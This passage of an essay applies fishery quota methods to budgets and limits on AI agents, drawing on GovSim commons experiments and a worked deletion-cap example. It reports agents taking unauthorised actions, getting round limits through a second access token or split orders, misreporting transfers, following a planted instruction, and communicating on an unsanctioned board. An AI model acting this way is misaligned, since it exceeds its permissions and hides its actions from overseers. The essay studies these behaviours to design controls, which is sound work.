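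In best-of-N sampling, however, the model's own output takes the place of the trusted behaviour. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports that agents took an unauthorised action in 15.2% of runs on average. For an agent with that rate, picking the best of four runs could raise it to as much as 61%. With seven or more runs, the bound exceeds 100% and so no longer limits the rate. To keep the rate below 1% with q at 0.1, the developer would need an agent that, before selection, takes an unauthorised action in fewer than one in a thousand runs.

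## Many agents drawing on one resource

The limits described so far mostly apply to one agent at a time. But a company may run hundreds of agents that use the same database or outside service. Each agent can stay within its own limit while together they demand more than the database or service can supply. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that some small code-hosting websites have already gone down because crawlers were competing to download training data from them.

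### Five fishers on one lake

Much of the research on this problem uses GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five language-model agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 t. Each month they privately choose their catches, which all come out of the lake at once. They then see what everyone took and can discuss it. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to 100 t. If the stock drops below 5 t, fishing ends. A run lasts at most 12 months.

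If the stock is h and the agents take x in total, then

next month's stock = 2(h − x), up to 100 t

so the stock shrinks whenever they take more than half of it. From a full lake they can take 50 t, or 10 t each. The other 50 t double to 100 t, and this can continue for ever. If they take 12 t each, 40 t remain and double to 80 t. Another 60 t leaves 20 t, which double to 40 t. In the third month the agents want 60 t again and empty the lake.

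In 2024 Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on the fishing lake and on two problems with the same arithmetic, a shared pasture and a polluted river. With most models, the resource collapsed within 12 months in every run. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full year in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo with 40%. When a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell to 33.3%.

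The monthly discussion helped the agents conserve the resource. Without it, the four best models overused the resource by 22%. Prompting the agents to consider what would happen if everyone did the same added four months to the average run. However, the prompt also gave the sustainable catch for that month, which the agents would otherwise have had to work out, so the improvement may come from the number as much as from the moral question.

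### Stronger models and mixed groups

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing test with three runs per model. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and the newer DeepSeek-V3 lasted all 12 months in every run. GPT-4o was overcautious, catching about 71 t per agent over the year out of a possible 120 t. Agents running the smaller GPT-4o-mini took 20 t each and emptied the lake in the first month. With the "what if everyone" prompt, they lasted the year and caught the full 120 t each.

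A single agent that overfishes could ruin a group. One GPT-4o-mini agent did no lasting harm in a group with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, but when the other four were GPT-4-turbo agents, the fishery lasted less than four months on average. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, only one run in three lasted the year. The GPT-4o-mini agents cut their catches once the others explained the problem, but the agents could not talk until after the first harvest. If two agents take 20 t each and three take 10 t each, the lake drops to 60 t in a month, and the group must then take less than 30 t in total for it to recover.

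The wording of the task also mattered. Curvo and colleagues kept the same mathematical structure but replaced the fishery with a shared house where rubbish piled up unless the agents removed it. Eight models that had failed at fishing also took this test, and five of them succeeded in every run. A model's success with one shared resource is therefore weak evidence of how it will treat another.

### Groups of hundreds

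To study larger groups, Willis and colleagues had three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) write strategies and translate them into code. The code could then play in groups of up to 256 without querying the model each round. The researchers prompted for selfish behaviour in half the strategies and for concern for the group in the other half.

In one common-pool game, n players each take either 1/(2n) or 1/n of the stock every round. If everyone takes the smaller amount, half remains and the stock grows back to its full size. If everyone takes the larger amount, the stock is gone in one round.

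A single greedy player does much less visible damage in a large group. Under the game's growth rule, a player who doubles its catch reduces a full stock to 84% by the next round in a group of four, but only to 99% in a group of 64. Each of the 64 players could reasonably conclude that its own choice hardly matters, but if all of them act on this, they empty the stock.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of users with better results. They scored each group from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best). The average settled at 91% in groups of four and 15% in groups of 64. They suggest that small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperative agents, which then do so well that other users copy them.

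Good instructions weren't always enough, either. Groups of 64 made up only of Gemini's group-minded strategies still scored just 50%. These players could not talk to one another or choose a catch between the two amounts. Willis and colleagues present the results as signs of risk, not as forecasts.

### Working out a share without talking

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) found a way to make GovSim agents cooperate without communicating. Before acting, each agent must decide whether the agents are all working on the same thing or already have separate parts, and whether the task requires them to act together, divide something up or take turns. It then works out a division for the whole group and takes the part that matches its own label, from A0 to A4. Agents that reason alike should arrive at the same division.

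All the agents ran the same fairly small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Over 50 games on the lake, ordinary agents lasted 46.5% of the 12 months on average, and agents using the new method lasted 99.0%. The best rival method reached 84.2% on the lake, and its total harvest on the pasture was about the same as the new method's. These percentages are not comparable with the 2024 figures, which count the share of runs that lasted the whole year.

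Asking agents to predict one another gave mixed results. Under three such methods, fishing on the lake lasted for 29%, 63% and 81% of the year. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent that expects the others to fish heavily has a reason to fish first.

With the new method, survival on the lake also did not fall as the number of agents sharing the same 100 t rose to 20. With 100 agents, however, the sustainable share is half a tonne each. The rules allow only whole tonnes, so half the agents would have to take one tonne each while the other half took nothing.

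In longer games, an occasional mistake could end a run. Half the pasture runs had ended by round 12 and half the pollution runs by round 28. The agents usually divided the sustainable half of the resource by five, but in the round that ended a run they divided all of it. If one agent made this mistake on a full lake, it would take 20 t instead of 10 t and the lake would hold 80 t the next month, but if all five made it, nothing would be left. A group in which all five made the mistake in only 1% of months would have about a 30% chance of lasting 120 months.

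### What the agents already know

GovSim agents know exactly how many fish are in the lake and how fast they multiply, while fishery managers can only estimate both. Suppose the five agents each aim to take a tenth of the stock, the correct share, but overestimate the stock by 25%. Together they then take 62.5% of the real stock each month. Even after the remaining fish reproduce, the stock is a quarter smaller than the month before, and it falls below 5 t within a year.

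*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) studies a harder case, where agents do not know the resource's capacity or how many others are using it. At each step, the agents decide whether to try for access, and they lose something with every attempt.

Agents can also act on out-of-date information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers, one able to handle six jobs a round and the other two. In one test, both servers worked throughout and the agents could see the previous round's traffic. All 16 chose the larger server. The ten agents whose jobs it couldn't handle all switched to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting then all went back to the larger one. The same thing happened in all 12 groups. The agents took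 at least four rounds to finish work that would have taken two if they had split up between the servers.

In another test, the larger server had recovered from a failure, but the status report was two rounds old and still showed it as down. The researchers showed nine waiting agents a record of a successful request to that server. In the runs where the instructions explained that the server could recover, every agent running Claude Haiku 5.5 then chose it. Six jobs succeeded, three failed and the smaller server stood idle. The record had corrected each agent's belief about the larger server but hadn't helped the group divide the work.

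### How harmless limits add up

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a minute and a company limits each of 30 agents to 50. Together, the agents can make 1,500 requests a minute, which is more than the service can handle, even though each limit looks safe because one agent can use at most 5% of the capacity.

This may go unnoticed for a long time. If each agent is busy 40% of the time and uses its full allowance when busy, average demand is only 600 requests a minute. Demand exceeds capacity when at least 21 agents are busy at once, which happens in less than one minute in a thousand if they work independently. But if the same event sets them all off, such as an error that makes every agent retry, they are all busy in the same minutes. The service is then overloaded 40% of the time, even though the limits and average demand haven't changed.

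Agents that run the same model on the same instructions are especially likely to act together, as the server experiments show. Keeping agents separate does not guarantee that they act independently, so limits meant to be separate may not stay that way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes using an unsanctioned message board.

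To be sure of staying within capacity, someone has to add up the agents' limits and keep the total below 1,000 requests. With 30 agents, that means about 33 each. An organisation can do this for its own agents, but when several organisations share a service, the provider may be the only one who can see the total.

### Shared limits, fixed shares and limits that tighten

The simplest remedy is one limit for the whole group, like the ceiling that closed the krill fishery early in 2025 and 2026. It caps the total however many agents there are, but gives each one a reason to use the resource before the others do. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure of this kind, in which agents that each act reasonably use up a shared daily credit for an outside service. The paper recommends monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that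 increase with repeated breaches.

Fixed shares remove the reason to race, since an agent gains nothing by going first. They also stop one runaway agent from using up everyone's allowance. But an idle agent's share goes unused even when another agent runs short, and someone has to recalculate the shares whenever an agent joins. If a sixth fisher joined with its own 10 t share, the total catch would rise to 60 t and start the same decline as when five fishers took 12 t each. Fixed shares also work only if the operator ties each one to an identity the agent can't choose.

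Both remedies have the weakness of a fixed fishing quota, because the limit stays the same when the resource shrinks. Suppose pollution reduces the lake's fish stock to 90 t. A total limit of 50 t then destroys the fishery, whether the agents share it or have 10 t each. The table compares this fixed limit with a limit of 9% of the current stock for each agent.

| Month | Stock with a total catch of 50 t (t) | Stock with 9% for each agent (t) |
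|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 80 | 99 |
| 3 | 60 | 100 |
| 4 | 20 | 100 |
| 5 | gone | 100 |

Under the percentage limit, the agents catch 45 t a month from a full lake instead of 50 t. A limit of 10% each would let them catch 50 t, but the lake would stay at 90 t instead of recovering.

The way a limit tightens can also reward agents for asking for too much. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* describes a 2026 experiment in which five agents share a server with a fixed computing budget of 20 units a round. The server cuts everyone's allocation if their combined requests are too high. Suppose it cuts in proportion to each agent's request. If four agents ask for 4 units and the fifth asks for 8, the total is 24, and the server scales every request down by a sixth. The fifth agent gets 6.7 units and the others get 3.3 each, so it still gains by asking for more. Basing each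 agent's share on the server's capacity, regardless of how much the agent requests, removes this incentive.

The agents may not agree to such a rule on their own. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets GovSim agents write rules as short programs and vote on them. According to the paper, agents wrote rules that would have saved the group, including rules that removed members, but then voted them down. A limit set by the operator does not depend on the agents' votes.

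A limit that tightens depends on an accurate count of what is left. On the lake, a limit of 9% per agent keeps the stock from shrinking only if the agents overestimate it by no more than 11%. Lowering the limit to 8% allows for an overestimate of up to 25%, but reduces the catch from a full lake by another 5 t a month.

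## Where the comparison between fish stocks and agents holds and where it fails

The case for setting agents' budgets the way fishery managers set quotas depends on six premises:

1. Whatever the limit protects grows back, or people can repair it.
2. The unit of the limit rises and falls with the harm.
3. Someone can see the damage building up in time to prevent the worst of it.
4. Whatever the limit applies to does not adapt to it.
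5. Mistakes are many and small, so no single one is a disaster.
6. Someone will lower the limit when the evidence calls for it, even under pressure to keep it high.

None of these holds without qualification for agents, and several failed in the fisheries too.

| Case | What was counted | What was unknown | What the limit responded to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern cod | Tonnes landed | Size of the stock | An estimate that was far too high | Collapse |
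| Anchoveta, 1972 | Tonnes landed | Supply of young fish | Average conditions | Collapse |
| Anchoveta, 2026 | Tonnes and juveniles | Effect of warm water | Surveys and catch reports | Season stopped at a quarter of the quota |
| Whales, 1932–72 | Blue Whale Units | Numbers of each species | Very little | Total kept, species depleted |
| Catch Limit Algorithm | Whales | Stock size and productivity | Surveys and their precision | Held in most simulations |
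| US West Coast fish | Tonnes | True overfishing limit | Stock estimate and its uncertainty | Limits mostly kept, large later revisions |
| Antarctic krill | Tonnes in the whole region | Effect on predators | Nothing since 1991 | Total nearly kept, catch concentrated |
| Token budgets | Tokens or money | What a task needs | Running total | Stops long loops, misses cheap harmful actions |
| Deletion cap | Deletions per hour | Value of each item | Recent deletions | No controlled test |
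| Impact penalties | Change to a simulated world | Which changes matter | Comparison with a baseline | Worked on small grids with the right baseline |
| Simulated lake | Tonnes per agent | What the other agents will take | No outside limit | Most 2024 models emptied it |

### Earlier comparisons with natural resources

Writers on AI governance usually compare AI with other technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) names nuclear power, the internet and aviation as common choices. Comparisons with fisheries are rarer. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) takes Maine's lobster fishery as a model for AI institutions. Fishers from the same harbour defend informal territories by first warning offenders, then interfering with their traps or destroying their gear, and finally shutting them out. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) gives agents in a simulated fishery rules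 adapted from the FAO's code of conduct for responsible fishing, such as honest reporting of catches. Reid and colleagues draw on research into shared resources when they recommend quotas and penalties for agents. These works are mainly about how the users of a resource police one another. No published work seems to apply the methods for setting fishing quotas to agent budgets in detail.

Proposals to cap the resources of advanced AI mostly apply to whole industries or types of system. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) borrows resource caps from economists who reject growth as a goal, and suggests limiting the energy use of data centres or setting "compute budgets". *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes legal ceilings on how much agency developers may build into a system, similar to emission standards.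 It also cites proposals for treaties that would cap the computing power used for training. All of these schemes would still require someone to decide how high to set the limit.

### Repairable and irreversible changes

A fishing quota can be sustainable only because fish breed. If a stock's growth rate is zero, its sustainable catch is zero, and a quota only determines how long the stock lasts.

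An agent's irreversible actions are like fishing a stock that never breeds. Suppose a company has 1,000 old records with no backup. If an agent is allowed to delete five an hour, the records are gone after 200 hours. If it is instead allowed to delete 1% of the remaining records each hour, the loss slows as the records run down but doesn't stop, leaving about 370 after 100 hours and 90 after 240.

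A refilling allowance makes sense for changes that people can repair, provided it refills no faster than they can make the repairs. If engineers can restore eight workloads an hour and the agent may delete 20 an hour, the backlog can grow by 12 an hour. Irreversible changes need either a fixed allowance that never refills or a person's approval each time.

Telling which changes are repairable is harder than it looks. According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), something can be restored exactly only if someone has a complete record of the earlier state, whoever made the change already has the authority to write that state back, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the changed version. A company can delete a message it has published, for example, but people who read it still know what it said.

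Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read, they put 115 (57%) in the least reversible class and 49 in the two classes where someone can restore the earlier state or come acceptably close. These are draft labels based on each tool's broadest use, and they don't show how often agents use each tool. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI's help, 75 of 148 ratings matched the labels. In 67 of the other 73, Sufi rated the tool harder to undo than its label indicated.

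Repair can also cause damage. In tests on text files, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased whatever a colleague had written since. Repair can be expensive too. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) defines an action as reversible within a budget if undoing it costs no more than a stated amount. The strictest version of the definition requires this even in the worst case. If there is no acceptable way to undo an action, the agent can ask a person before taking it.

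The attention of the people who review an agent's requests may be the closest thing an agent system has to a fish stock. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guard programs, one that refers five actions a day to a reviewer and one that refers 500. The second uses up the reviewer's attention on routine requests, so a dangerous one is more likely to get through. Attention recovers with rest, so a daily limit on requests is reasonable, although the paper's results come from a model, not a study of people.

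The premise therefore holds only for changes that can be repaired. Even a fish stock that can grow back may take a long time, as northern cod did.

### Whether the unit matches the harm

Tonnes landed are a fairly good measure of what fishing does to a stock, because every fish landed is one fewer in the sea. They work less well when the location of the catch matters, as it does for krill. Most units for agents are worse measures of impact. The number of deletions an agent makes is only loosely related to the harm it does, and the number of tokens it uses is hardly related at all.

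*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the risk of losing control grows with the computing power devoted to agents, because more dangerous plans need more of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that extra resources can also improve checking, monitoring and recovery. Both can be right, since more computing power across the industry may produce more dangerous agents, while one coding agent with too few tokens may skip the test that would have caught its mistake. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, regulating agents by the computing power they use while running has significant pitfalls.

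A better unit is the loss that would remain after every attempt at repair. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, tested this measure on a simulated company with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable loss in a day. A price alert then prompted all the agents to buy at once. With limits only on individual agents, losses averaged 2.4 times the tolerable amount with 50 agents and reached 48 times with 1,000.

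A shared budget kept losses within the tolerance in all 300 runs. For each order, 52% of its value counted against the budget, a loss that only one order in 20 exceeds, and any order that would take the total past $250,000 was blocked. Orders lost 25% of their value on average, so when the budget was fully used, actual losses were about 48% of the tolerance. When some orders were refundable and others final, counting each order's likely loss against the budget let the agents complete 1.8 times as much business as counting its full value.

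These results depend on accurate charges. When the charges were half the correct amount, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs, and nothing in the accounts showed it. When the charges were four times the correct amount, the agents completed only 5% of the business they proposed, which managers would soon notice. With a fixed fishing quota, too, an error that allows too much is harder to notice than one that allows too little.

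Tokens therefore fail this test. Counts of similar actions pass it roughly, and estimated losses do better if someone can estimate them well.

### Seeing the damage in time

Fishery managers cannot count the fish in a stock directly, but they often have years to correct a mistake. Software can keep an exact count of the files or servers an agent can access, but the agent may destroy them all before anyone checks the count.

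Mohammadi also tried a circuit breaker, which stopped all purchases once recorded losses reached the company's tolerance. With instant information, losses exceeded the tolerance by 3%. When the information arrived 50 steps late, as long as the burst of buying lasted, losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance, almost as much as with no shared limit.

People watching an agent may not notice the damage either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of tests for particular faults. It also cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before someone intervenes. Such close supervision may not last. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the amount of work agents do can grow without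 bound and exceed people's limited capacity to check it.

The premise fails for agents as it did for cod, but agents allow a remedy that fisheries lack. Software can inspect a request and refuse it before anything happens, whereas dock inspectors weigh fish after they have been caught.

Some protections need no measurement. Froese and Pauly note that managers can apply four of their five principles of sustainable fishing without knowing the current size of the stock. Two of these are letting fish reproduce before catching them and keeping some areas closed to fishing. For an agent, the equivalent of a closed area is a backup it cannot reach.

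### How fishers respond to quotas

Unlike fish, the people who catch them react to a quota. *Human behaviour* (Fulton, Smith and colleagues, 2011) calls this the key source of uncertainty in fisheries management.

World Ocean Review's *Classic approaches to fisheries management* describes how fishers usually respond to limits. When a fleet shares one quota, each crew races to catch as much as it can before the season closes. When the quota counts tonnes, crews throw back less valuable fish so that only the best ones count against it. When managers limit fishing time instead, owners add capacity. By the end of the 1980s, the Pacific halibut season lasted three days a year, and the fleet caught as much in that time as it once had in a whole year. Crews may also misreport their catch or switch to a species that has no quota.

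An agent corresponds to the fisher rather than the fish, so it may change its behaviour in response to a limit. A cap on the number of orders encourages an agent to place larger ones, much as a quota in tonnes encourages fishers to favour more valuable fish. An agent that has used up its deletions could overwrite files with blank ones, and a count of deletions would not record this. Such a workaround, like the PocketOS agent's use of a second access token, need not be a deliberate attempt to cheat.

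Mohammadi simulated a deliberate version, in which agents split $1.5 million into orders small enough to pass their individual limits, and the full amount went through. The shared budget let through only $459,000, however finely the agents divided the sum, because it counted the amount at risk, not the number of orders. But when agents could pass off nonrefundable transfers as refundable, losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs.

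Agents might also multiply. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) applies population models to agents and considers the risk that a group of them secretly acquires resources and uses those resources to start more agents. The fishery equivalent would be a fleet that builds its own boats. *How to Count AIs* (2026) explains that an agent can do more with more computing power and nothing without it. Whoever controls the supply therefore has leverage over the agent, but the agent also has a reason to find another supply.

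Fisheries have found remedies for some of these responses. Researchers at Duke University analysed 39 US fisheries and concluded that dividing the quota into individual shares slowed the race to fish, according to Mongabay's *Protecting fish and fishers* (2017). *An Integrated Approach Is Needed for Ecosystem Based Fisheries Management* reports that groundfish crews in British Columbia quickly changed how they fished and caught fewer unwanted species once every boat had to carry an observer. The premise fails for both fishers and agents, but an operator can watch agents much more closely, because software can record every action an agent takes through it, while observers at sea are expensive.

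Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the thresholds at which a shared system starts to restrict its users, so that agents can't exploit those thresholds. South African fishing companies, by contrast, accepted their quotas partly because they had agreed to the formula in advance. Within one organisation, the operator can show the formula to the people who depend on the agents and hide it from the agents.

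### Small errors and total ones

A fishing quota limits the total of small harms. If a fleet takes slightly too much in one year, managers can make up for it by lowering the next quota. An agent's budget works the same way when the harms it limits are small and separate.

A budget gives much less protection when a single action can cause all the damage. Suppose each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. An agent that takes 10,000 actions has a 63% chance of causing at least one. Capping it at 1,000 actions reduces that chance to about 10%, but doesn't make a disaster any less severe. For actions like these, a ban or a second person's approval is better than an allowance.

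*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for a limit on how strongly general-purpose AI systems optimise for their goals, because a loss of control would be irreversible and nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation would cause it. Fishery managers can learn from a bad year, but AI developers who lost control of a system might have no chance to use what they learned.

Small errors can also occur together. Mohammadi's simulation normally assumes that the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average. When the event that triggered the buying also cut recovery to 25%, losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, although the accounts still showed the budget as intact. Raising the charges five steps into the 50-step burst reduced that share only to 39%. Peru's anchoveta quota had the same weakness when El Niño arrived in 1972. The premise holds for little beyond routine actions whose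 errors are independent.

### Lowering the limit under pressure

The fishery record gives little reason to rely on this premise. Canada exceeded its own target for cod in 1989, and Peru reopened the anchoveta fishery in March 1972 against its scientists' advice. The National Academies' *Marine Protected Areas* (2001) explains that fishers have an incentive to keep fishing because they have bills to pay now, while the benefit of leaving fish in the sea comes later and they may have to share it with newcomers.

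Laws do not always prevent this. *Myopic fisheries managers toy with a new tragedy of the commons* (2025), a Blue Marine Foundation commentary published by Mongabay, describes a case the foundation brought under Britain's 2020 Fisheries Act. The appeal court upheld ministers' discretion to set quotas, including a Celtic Sea cod quota as large as the whole spawning population.

Some fisheries offer better examples. Peru halted its 2026 season at great cost. Meadows (1999) contrasts Canada with Norway, which had more cod than it could process and sent some to Canada's idle fish plants. She concludes that it is crazy to save jobs for a short time by endangering the fish those jobs depend on. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Fisheries Managers Should Promote Solutions That Ease Debates Over Harvest Limits* recommends science-based procedures for setting catch limits, which leave less to argue about each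 year.

An agent's limit is easier to lower than a fishing quota in one respect, because an operator can do it in seconds and no crew loses its income. But a company that depends on its agents may have customers waiting, and there is little evidence about what companies do in that position. Reid and colleagues warn that when organisations share a resource, one that restrains its agents soon loses out to others that do not. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that operators may expand a system's role over time, so its initial restrictions are a poor guide to later ones. A safer rule lowers the limit automatically unless someone records a reason to keep it.

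### Objections to budgets

Budgets reduce the useful work an agent can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses the related idea of limiting how strongly an agent optimises, but does not expect the benefits to justify the drawbacks, because the limit would weaken all of the agent's planning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes that methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities are not always reliable or competitive in practice.

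A budget for harmful actions restricts useful work less, because the agent can still read, plan and write drafts freely. In Mohammadi's simulation, a budget equal to the company's tolerance let through all routine purchases before the price alert and 14% of those in the burst that followed. Half that budget still let through 93% of the routine purchases. The company lost more business after the burst, when the agents had used up the budget and had to wait for a new one. Letting a human authority approve up to 50 more orders restored later business to 93% of normal but put another $75,000 at risk. Routine demand in this simulation used about 85% of the budget, and a company with less spare budget would lose more business.

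Another objection is that developers should give agents better judgement instead of budgets, since a careful engineer does not need a cap on deletions. Better judgement would prevent many mistakes, and it is a good reason to raise the limits of an agent that has proved reliable. But it cannot make an action reversible. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) points out that even a better planner cannot unsend an email. The paper also considers users who change their instructions halfway through a task. If the agent has already done something that conflicts with the new instructions and cannot be remedied, no later plan can fully satisfy those instructions, even if every action was right when the agent took it.

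Good judgement also depends on good information. The agent that deleted about 200 workloads was using a list whose filter had failed, and the scientists who overestimated northern cod were competent but relied on a misleading survey.

Fisheries may also be too gloomy a guide, because developers can copy and test software, which nobody can do with an ocean. A developer can run the same agent a thousand times in a copy of the company's systems and compare two budgets within days, whereas the whaling scientists could run their tests only on simulated whales. This is the most important advantage agents have over fisheries, and developers should use it before they set a limit.

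Testing still has limits. If 300 runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be up to about 1%, and it takes about 30,000 clean runs to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. Foster adds that developers can inspect an ordinary program's rules before running it, while an agent decides what to do as it goes. Developers can test how well an agent tends to plan, but not the particular plan it will carry out next month. A test copy of the system also leaves out the real customers who would receive the agent's emails.

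Copies of an agent share its weaknesses. Mohammadi analysed public test records in which agents working on different tasks came across the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of them took the same outside action, such as making a payment or sending a message. A company that runs a thousand copies of one agent therefore can't expect their errors to cancel out.

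## Setting a budget for one agent, worked through

Suppose a company has an agent that deletes unneeded workloads from its computing cluster. The company, the agent and all the numbers are invented, but the methods for choosing the agent's daily cap come from fisheries.

The company's staff can restore 10 wrongly deleted workloads a day. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) lists people's attention, along with money and risk, among the limits on how much an agent can safely do alone, and here attention is the tightest limit. In tests, 2% of the agent's deletions were wrong. At that rate, 500 deletions would produce 10 mistakes, which suggests a cap of 500 a day.

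This naive cap has the same fault as a fishing quota set exactly at the maximum sustainable yield. On a day with 14 mistakes, four are left waiting, while on a day with six, the staff have spare time they can't save for later. Even if the 2% estimate is exactly right and mistakes occur independently, about 12 will be waiting on average after a month and 46 after a year.

### A margin for the error rate

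The estimate may also be wrong. Suppose the company tested the agent on four clusters and found error rates of 0.6%, 1.4%, 2.9% and 6.6%. On a logarithmic scale, these centre on 2% and have a spread, σ, of about 1. Pooling the tests would hide the differences between clusters. If the pooled tests contained 10 mistakes in 500 deletions, chance alone would give a σ of only about 0.3. Fisheries scientists similarly found that repeated assessments of a stock differed by more than each assessment's own margin of error.

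The margin formula used on the US West Coast gives a cap of 500 × exp(zσ), where z depends on the accepted chance that mistakes will exceed what the staff can repair. For a 10% chance, z is −1.28.

| Accepted chance | Cap if σ = 0.5 | Cap if σ = 1 | Cap if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 470 | 441 | 389 |
| 25% | 357 | 255 | 130 |
| 10% | 263 | 139 | 39 |

The company accepts a 10% chance, so its cap is 139 a day. That is stricter than any regional council in American fisheries, where the lowest chance used is 25%, according to a report by the CCIEA Team (2024), a group of scientists advising the Pacific council. The team also found that at 45%, changes in σ have little effect on the quota. Likewise, in the table, quadrupling σ at 45% lowers the cap by only 17%, so an operator who accepts nearly even odds gains little protection from estimating the uncertainty honestly.

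A cap of 139 amounts to assuming that 7.2% of deletions are wrong. *CASEL* (2026) describes a similar method, which adds an upper estimate of each action's expected harm to a running total and blocks any action that would take the total over a budget. With a budget of 10 mistakes and an estimate of 0.072 per deletion, the agent could make about 139 deletions. A short proof shows that expected harm stays within the budget if no estimate is lower than the true expected harm. Here there is a 10% chance that 7.2% is too low, so the company also needs a way to correct the cap.

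### Lowering the cap as mistakes build up

The company counts the mistakes awaiting repair each morning. If there are 20 or fewer, the agent may make its full 139 deletions. If there are more, with M standing for the number waiting,

cap = 139 × (100 − M) / 80

so the cap falls in a straight line and reaches zero at 100. The two thresholds represent two and ten days of repair work.

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) contains the closest published match, a rule for companies adapted from the way engineers run large websites. The company sets a target percentage of correct decisions, and the allowed shortfall is the error budget. A target of 98% over 10,000 decisions allows 200 errors. As the agent uses up this budget, its freedom to act may shrink or stay the same, but not grow. Telukunta and colleagues don't say how fast it should shrink. Their three studies classify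 past failures, available tools and existing deployments, so they don't test the rule.

### Testing the cap in wrong worlds

Before using the rule, the company can simulate it with error rates it doesn't expect. Punt and colleagues recommend dividing such trials into a reference set, usually the most plausible cases, and a robustness set, usually less likely cases that could do serious harm. An error rate of 20% belongs in the robustness set, since it has about a 1% chance under the assumptions behind the margin.

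The table shows how many mistakes are waiting after 30 days under four policies. It uses average numbers of mistakes and assumes that the staff notice each one the day it happens.

| True error rate | Fixed cap of 500 | Fixed cap of 139 | Feedback from 500 | Feedback from 139 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 450 | 0 | 68 | 0 |
| 10% | 1,200 | 117 | 84 | 42 |
| 20% | 2,700 | 534 | 92 | 71 |

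At an error rate of 20%, the backlog of unrepaired mistakes grows by about 18 a day indefinitely under the fixed cap of 139 deletions a day. With feedback, the cap falls until the agent makes 50 deletions a day. Ten of those are wrong, which is as many as the staff can repair in a day, so the backlog then stays at 71.

*Implementing the precautionary approach into fisheries management* simulates more than 80 harvest rules to compare these two protections, margins for uncertainty and thresholds for a depleted stock. For the agent, feedback seems to make the margin unnecessary. If it starts at 500 deletions a day, it also settles at 50 when the error rate is 20%, and it can do far more work when the rate is 2%.

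The margin helps when mistakes take time to appear. Suppose the error rate is 20% and people notice a missing workload only after a week. Under the feedback rule, an agent that starts from 500 makes about 810 mistakes before the rule stops it, compared with about 300 if it starts from 139. Even with the lower start, the known backlog peaks at 179 and the agent is idle for 15 days. Once the backlog clears, the agent speeds up again before people notice its new mistakes, and the cycle repeats.

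The company could avoid most of this with a trial period, like the two weeks of test fishing that open a Peruvian anchoveta season. With a cap of 20 deletions a day, the agent would make only 28 mistakes in the first week at the 20% error rate. If the staff held the cap at 20 while they waited, they would know by the end of the second week that the true rate was far above 2%.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

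Some mistakes may never come to light. Suppose again that 20% of deletions are wrong, but people notice only half of the mistakes. The rule then settles at 100 deletions a day, 20 of them wrong. Staff learn of 10 mistakes and repair them, but the other 10 go unnoticed. After 100 days, the company has about 1,000 damaged or missing workloads that it doesn't know about.

The known backlog in this case is 42, compared with 71 when people notice everything. It looks smaller because people notice less of it, much as high catch rates hid the decline of northern cod.

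The staff could expose the problem by inspecting 20 randomly chosen deletions a day, estimating the number of unnoticed mistakes from the results and adding that estimate to the backlog. The cap would then fall until the agent made only about 20 deletions a day, which is as many as the staff can inspect. This is a severe cut, but it gives the company a reason to find out why people miss so many mistakes.

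The checks can also fail. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reports that 67 automatic checks on a working agent system had run empty text for months and so could not have detected anything. It recommends causing violations deliberately to see whether the checks catch them. The cleanup company could do this by deleting 20 dummy workloads and counting how many deletions its monitoring reports. If the monitoring reports 10, the company should assume about half of the real mistakes go unnoticed too, although dummies may be easier or harder to miss than real workloads.

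### One fault that makes every deletion wrong

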